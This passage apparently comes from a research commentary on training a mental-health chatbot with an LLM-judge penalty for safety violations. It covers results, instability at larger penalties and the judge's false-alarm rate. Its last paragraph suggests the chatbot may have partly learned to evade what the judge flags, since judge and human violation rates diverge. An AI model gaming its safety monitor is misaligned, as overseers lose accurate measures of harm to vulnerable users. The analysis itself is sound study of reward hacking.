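| Trained, no penalty | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained, penalty of 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Training for skill alone made the chatbot slightly less safe. The small penalty removed most of the violations without lowering the skill score.

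One of the violations is giving medical opinions or recommending medication. The other three are failures to respond to a crisis, to abuse, or to a patient's trouble with daily life. Li and Shi advise against penalizing omissions, but here those penalties discourage inaction. A chatbot that says as little as possible would commit three violations, and it can't avoid them by ending early because every conversation lasts ten turns.

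Training often became unstable with penalties of 0.2 and 1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the total reward falling below 0 early on and to the penalty restricting exploration too much. A negative reward can't by itself cause the instability, because group-relative training subtracts the mean. By the printed formula, the reward also would not usually have been negative at 0.2, because an untrained model averages about 1.4 points for its skills and would lose about 0.3 to penalties. It would lose more than it earned only if the code averaged the nine skill scores instead of adding them.

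A more likely cause is that a larger λ gives more weight to the judge's flags, many of which were wrong. On 116 conversations rated by clinicians, the judge caught 61 of 71 violations but also raised 68 false alarms. Huang and colleagues wanted a judge that errs toward false alarms, because missing a patient in crisis is worse than a needless warning. That makes sense for screening conversations, but in training every false alarm lowers the score of a reply that may have been good, and the penalty grows with λ.

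A penalty tied to a detector teaches a model to avoid detection as well as harm. Before training, the violation rate was 0.38 according to both the judge and the human raters. After training, it was 0.13 according to the judge and 0.20 according to the humans. The humans rated only 20 conversations from each model, so the gap may be chance, but one would expect a gap in this direction if the chatbot had partly learned what the judge flags.
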